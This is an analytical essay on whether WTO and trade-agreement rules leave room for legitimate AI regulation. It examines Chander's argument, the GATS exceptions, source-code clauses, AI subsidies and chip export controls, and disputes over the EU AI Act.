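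Delimatsis and Hoekman, in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, identify *Argentina – Financial Services* as the first dispute in which a government invoked the exception. The Appellate Body held that the exception can in principle justify a breach of any GATS obligation. But McGivern, a partner at the law firm White & Case, noted that neither side had appealed the meaning of "prudential reasons", which left it for a future dispute. A ban on software that might misprice risks and bankrupt an insurer would easily fit the exception. A ban on unfair refusals might fit where the software rejects claims, since claimants are policy holders, but rejected applicants are not policy holders yet. A ban that protects only dignity probably would not fit. The annex also forbids countries to use the exception to avoid their commitments.

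Chander leaves the opening clause of Article XIV, which bars arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions, to a footnote, although the American defence failed on that clause. Antigua complained about the exemption for horse racing, and also that the United States had prosecuted an Antiguan operator but not several comparable American companies. The Appellate Body refused to infer discrimination from five cases without evidence about the number of suppliers, the pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not prosecuting, and relied instead on the wording of the laws. An insurance ban that exempted a state-owned insurer would therefore be vulnerable, but a few lapses in enforcement would be weak evidence of discrimination.

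The Appellate Body also accepted that a tribunal need not compare how a country treats remote gambling with how it treats casinos. By analogy, the importing country might have to show only that it treats foreign AI insurers no worse than domestic AI insurers, not that it treats them as well as insurers who use staff. A ban applied equally to foreign and domestic AI insurers could then satisfy this part of the clause even if it breached national treatment. The complainant would do better to argue that the ban is a disguised restriction on trade, for instance with evidence that domestic insurers lobbied for it to keep out competitors.

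Chander concludes that existing rules do not clearly settle whether AI diagnosis is "like" human diagnosis, or whether a country may ban an AI-based insurer because it is likely to be biased or opaque. Whether the two kinds of diagnosis are alike may depend on how patients use them. Patients who use an app instead of seeing a doctor treat the two as substitutes, unlike those who use it to decide whether to see a doctor. If a country banned the insurer to prevent bias, a complainant could propose compulsory testing as an alternative, but testing would not make an opaque system easier for a rejected customer to understand.

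## Telling legitimate AI rules from protectionism

Chander suggests in a single sentence that governments could remedy the uncertainty in his two cases by agreeing on international frameworks for responsible AI. He does not say who would write them or whether a WTO tribunal would have to follow them. Existing law offers one way to give them force, since the GATS, like the agreement on technical barriers, gives some legal weight to voluntary international standards, as Jones (2023) explains in *Digital disruption*. Under the GATS article on domestic regulation, tribunals must take account of international organizations' standards when they judge a country's licensing and technical rules. Standards from private bodies probably do not count.

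Chander's work on privacy shows in more detail what such a framework might look like. In *Privacy and/or Trade* (2023), Chander and Schwartz found that more than sixty countries outside the European Union now assess whether another country's privacy laws are good enough for that country to receive personal data. These countries apply the test inconsistently, which favours the largest international companies because they can cope with so many regimes. Chander and Schwartz propose a global privacy agreement in which privacy experts would write the standards and the trade system would enforce them. A similar agreement on AI could settle in advance whether human review of automated refusals protects customers well enough, which a tribunal in the insurance case would otherwise have to decide by itself.

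Many privacy scholars think trade law should not judge privacy rules. Spiros Simitis, a German pioneer of data protection law, said, "Privacy is not bananas." Chander (2024), in *The Trade Origins of Privacy Law*, replies that food safety is a human right too, and that trade law lets countries protect the health of people who eat imported food. He thinks trade rules can likewise leave privacy intact while helping to expose protectionism disguised as privacy protection. He also argues that trade spread privacy law, because countries with strong laws wanted their citizens' data protected abroad and others passed laws to gain access to the European market.

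The food analogy works better for AI rules that address measurable risks. A regulator can measure how often a diagnostic app misses a cancer, just as a laboratory can measure the pesticide on a banana. But a tribunal cannot test whether it offends human dignity for a machine to refuse somebody insurance. A framework that covered rules based on dignity would have to record a moral agreement that governments may not have reached.

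Chander returned to the subject in a 2026 Georgetown Law podcast, *Privacy as a Non-Tariff Barrier to Trade*, with his colleagues Filippo Lancieri and Katrin Kuhlmann. They discussed whether the WTO's tools for dealing with non-tariff barriers can handle privacy regulation, and why courts keep striking down the arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Courts could likewise reject any AI framework that their own governments had agreed to.

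### The burden on the regulator

Irion, Kaminski and Yakovleva rejected Chander and Schwartz's proposal in a 2023 reply, *Privacy Peg, Trade Hole: Why We (Still) Shouldn't Put Data Privacy in Trade Law*. Yakovleva had criticised trade tribunals more broadly in an earlier article, summarised in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. She argued that WTO tribunals judged domestic rules by their economic impact instead of the government's intent, and largely ignored human rights law. In her view, this widened the meaning of "protectionism" and left countries to defend their rules mainly under the exceptions in trade law, where they bear the burden of proof.

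This is a serious problem for Chander, who defines a legitimate rule as a non-protectionist one. His definition depends on the rule's purpose, but a tribunal looks first at its effects, so even a government with no wish to favour local companies may have to rely on the exceptions.

In 2009, Wu had the opposite worry, that the exceptions would be a major hurdle to opening trade in online services. Both worries can be reasonable because some governments can use the exceptions better than others. *Data Flows and Trade Agreements*, a briefing by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, quotes the view that a complainant could challenge the necessity of the EU's privacy rules by pointing to less restrictive alternatives, such as the Canadian principle of accountability. Other scholars have suggested encryption or consent. The briefing also reports Kristina Irion's view that a country is unlikely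 to challenge the EU, but adds that it is less clear whether the United Kingdom, which is smaller, would avoid a challenge. A ministry in a small country therefore has to consider the risk of a challenge before it drafts a rule.

There is some evidence that threatened disputes delay regulation. In 2013, New Zealand's government said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain tobacco packaging law before introducing its own. Australia eventually won at the WTO, which supports Chander's claim that the rules leave room for legitimate regulation, but New Zealand had already delayed its law.

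Chander could reply that WTO law deters less than its critics fear. Companies cannot bring cases, and a country that loses must change its rule or face retaliation but does not normally pay for past losses. His answer on uncertainty is weaker because he concedes that the rules do not settle his own examples. Jones expects WTO members to challenge each other's AI policies and thinks tribunals would find it extremely hard to judge whether a measure discriminates unfairly while the technology and the policies are changing so fast. She also cites Neha Mishra, a trade scholar who thinks the exceptions leave enough room to regulate AI but still expects tribunals to struggle to tell legitimate measures from protectionist ones.

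### Source code and the new agreements

Some recent trade agreements restrict AI regulators more directly. In the trans-Pacific negotiations, the United States introduced a clause that stops governments from requiring access to a program's source code as a condition of importing, selling or using the program. Many later agreements copied the clause, and some extend it to algorithms. As Jones explains, the clause was aimed at rules in countries such as China, India and Nigeria that American companies regarded as forcing them to disclose their technology.

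The same clause can stop a regulator from inspecting a system it suspects of discrimination. Suppose a country wants to examine credit-scoring software before banks may use it. Testing the software on invented applicants might reveal that it treats two groups differently, but the regulator may need the code to find out why. Developers have already cited trade secrets to resist audits. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Our data is not for trade* that such clauses severely interfere with accountability and that the exceptions are extremely difficult to use in practice.

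Exceptions vary, however. Many agreements let authorities order changes to source code for law enforcement but do not give them access to the code. The 2022 digital agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore gives authorities access, including the bodies that check products before they reach the market. The United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the WTO's electronic commerce talks in 2023.

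This criticism does not apply to the agreements on which Chander bases his argument. On trade secrets, WTO law only requires governments to give companies a legal remedy for wrongful disclosure. But the criticism does bear on his solution, because it shows what governments tend to write when they negotiate new digital rules. Jones names three agreements with specific articles on AI: the one between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, and Singapore's agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom. In these articles, governments promise to cooperate and to develop AI policies that draw on international principles. The promises are so loose that a government could hardly break them. Only the agreement with the United Kingdom explicitly recognises a need to cooperate on problems such as unintended bias and algorithmic transparency.

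Governments have therefore made firm commitments to protect developers' code but only vague ones to address the harm AI may do. Jones attributes this partly to the influence of large technology companies, which reportedly spend €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels alone. An AI framework negotiated under the same pressures might restrict regulators more than the WTO agreements do. Chander and Schwartz's idea of having outside experts draft it would help, as long as the companies did not supply most of the experts.

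### Subsidies and export controls

Governments also favour their own AI companies by means other than regulation. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, looks at the money, computers and chips that developers need. The EU is building "AI factories", which offer supercomputers and support to start-ups and researchers but are open only to European entities. About seventeen Chinese cities have pledged vouchers that AI start-ups can spend on time in state-run data centres. In 2022, China directed state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027.

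Aaronson calls the United States an extreme example. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 and later restricted American investment in Chinese AI. She thinks one might call this a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, which benefits one country at the expense of others. American officials say the controls target military uses and are not meant to contain China's economic growth.

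Aaronson describes her cases as selective and says that most countries have not adopted such policies. She does not claim that every subsidy is protectionist. Computing schemes that exclude foreign companies may distort trade, even though governments did not design them to. Her article therefore does not establish how much AI trade these policies have diverted, but it shows that a government could pass Chander's test with a neutral AI law while reserving its supercomputers for domestic developers.

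WTO law covers some of these measures more fully than others. National treatment under the GATS can cover subsidies in sectors that a country has opened, but the EU's schedule reserves the right to limit subsidies to companies established on its territory. The WTO generally forbids export restrictions on goods, and China brought a complaint about the American chip controls in 2022. The United States answered that WTO tribunals cannot review matters of national security. If that defence were accepted, tribunals could not apply the necessity test used in the cases Chander discusses.

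### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is a good test of Chander's distinction. It applies to providers anywhere in the world whose AI reaches users in the EU, much as his idea of locally responsible AI would require. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its strictest conditions on "high-risk" systems in areas such as health care, employment and policing. Developers of general-purpose models, which other companies use to build products, must document the models and summarise their training data.

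The bans have applied since February 2025 and the obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The Office of the US Trade Representative has said that AI regulation could distort trade, according to Aaronson. Nagrath (2026) makes a fuller complaint in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns against foreign rules it considers harmful to American technology companies. Nagrath argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply so much of Europe's AI. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. The Act also places extra obligations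 on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Of the 12 developers that have probably crossed this threshold, seven are American and one is European.

These figures show that the Act affects many American companies, but not that it treats them worse. If American companies sell most of the AI in Europe, they will pay most of the cost of any AI law, even a neutral one. To show discrimination, a complainant would need to compare the share of American developers that face the extra duties with the share of competing European developers that do. Chander warns about thresholds that a country's own companies are all likely to stay below. One European developer has probably crossed the Act's threshold already, and the threshold measures computing power, which is at least somewhat related to what a model can do.

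Nagrath also objects that fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so 7% would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from its whole AI business. But the 7% ceiling applies to banned practices. The ceiling for general-purpose models is 3%, which for Microsoft would still be about $8.5 billion. A diversified European company would face the same calculation, so the rule penalises companies for being large and diversified rather than for being foreign.

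Her last argument is that Chinese companies escape these costs and can use the savings to catch up with American ones. They pay less because they sell very little in Europe, where Chinese chatbots receive 0.03% of the traffic. A Chinese developer that won more European customers would have to meet the same conditions, so the difference in costs is not the kind of favouritism between foreign countries that the GATS forbids.

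A WTO complaint could argue more strongly against two other rules, the ban on social scoring and the requirement that some high-risk systems get approval from a designated body before sale. Under the reasoning in the gambling case, the ban might be a "zero quota" if the EU has opened the relevant service, though the EU would have a strong public morals defence. On the approval requirement, an exporter's government could propose that the EU accept equivalent tests by qualified laboratories abroad, which might protect Europeans equally well while restricting trade less.

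The complainant would also look for signs of a protectionist motive. Aaronson quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, as saying in 2020 that "European data will be used for European companies in priority". The EU could reply that Breton was talking about data policy and that the Act's duties apply to companies of any nationality. Aaronson says that the Act's rules on disclosing training data are not intended to discriminate, though others could see them as discriminatory because most high-risk models are American or Chinese. On this evidence, the EU's policy of openly reserving its supercomputers for Europeans fails Chander's test more clearly than the AI Act does.

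The EU has defended its technology laws mainly as a matter of sovereignty, which alone would not be a defence at the WTO. *How Europe Can Expand Digital Trade to Challenge Big Tech's Antiregulatory Push*, a Tech Policy Press commentary hostile to the large platforms, says that European leaders recognised President Trump's demands as an attack on governments' right to regulate. *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Brussels has repeatedly refused to consider repealing the Digital Services Act, which covers content moderation, or the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition.

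Governments can also raise objections in WTO committees without starting a case. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American advocacy group, has urged the US government to take foreign trade barriers to the committees on technical barriers and services. It would reserve litigation for clear violations, and it opposes retaliatory tariffs, which it says would hurt American consumers and companies. A committee could be a good place to discuss foreign testing under the AI Act, since the EU could change how it approves products without giving up the law.

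### Pressure outside the WTO

American politicians have shown more interest in tariffs. In August 2025, Trump threatened "additional tariffs" on countries with "digital taxes, legislation or ...", according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs (Risvas 2026, *The US Supreme Court Decision on Tariffs*). But the president has other powers, including Section 301 of US trade law, which allows retaliation against foreign practices that the US government judges unfair.

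In *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025), ITIF had already called for Section 301 investigations of the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and what it considers discriminatory enforcement of the EU's privacy law. In July 2026, members of Congress urged Trump to investigate the two acts, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). These demands focused on platform and privacy rules, not the AI Act, but the United States could use the same procedure against AI rules.

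A Section 301 investigation would remove most of the protection Chander sees in trade law. The US government would decide whether the foreign rule was unfair, and the other country could not rely on an independent tribunal to weigh its reasons. Whether that country kept its rule might then depend on how much American trade it could afford to lose.

A WTO case would at least have independent judges, but the winner might not be able to enforce the ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Panels still issue rulings, but the case stalls if the loser appeals, because the WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending and will not authorise retaliation without an adopted report.

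The EU, China and a number of other members have got round this by agreeing to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. An EU complaint about Chinese AI rules could therefore still produce an enforceable ruling. The United States has not joined, so the EU could block a US win against the AI Act by appealing, and the United States could do the same if the EU won a case against an American rule.

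Chander's chapter relies heavily on Appellate Body rulings, though it came out after that body had stopped working. Panels can still follow those rulings, but no appeal court is available to settle new questions, such as whether AI diagnosis is "like" a doctor's. This makes agreed frameworks more useful, but it also leaves more to bargaining power. According to Chander's history of privacy law, the United States kept its access to foreign data without passing a comprehensive privacy law because its economic weight let it negotiate special arrangements. A small country defending an unusual AI rule could not expect the same treatment.
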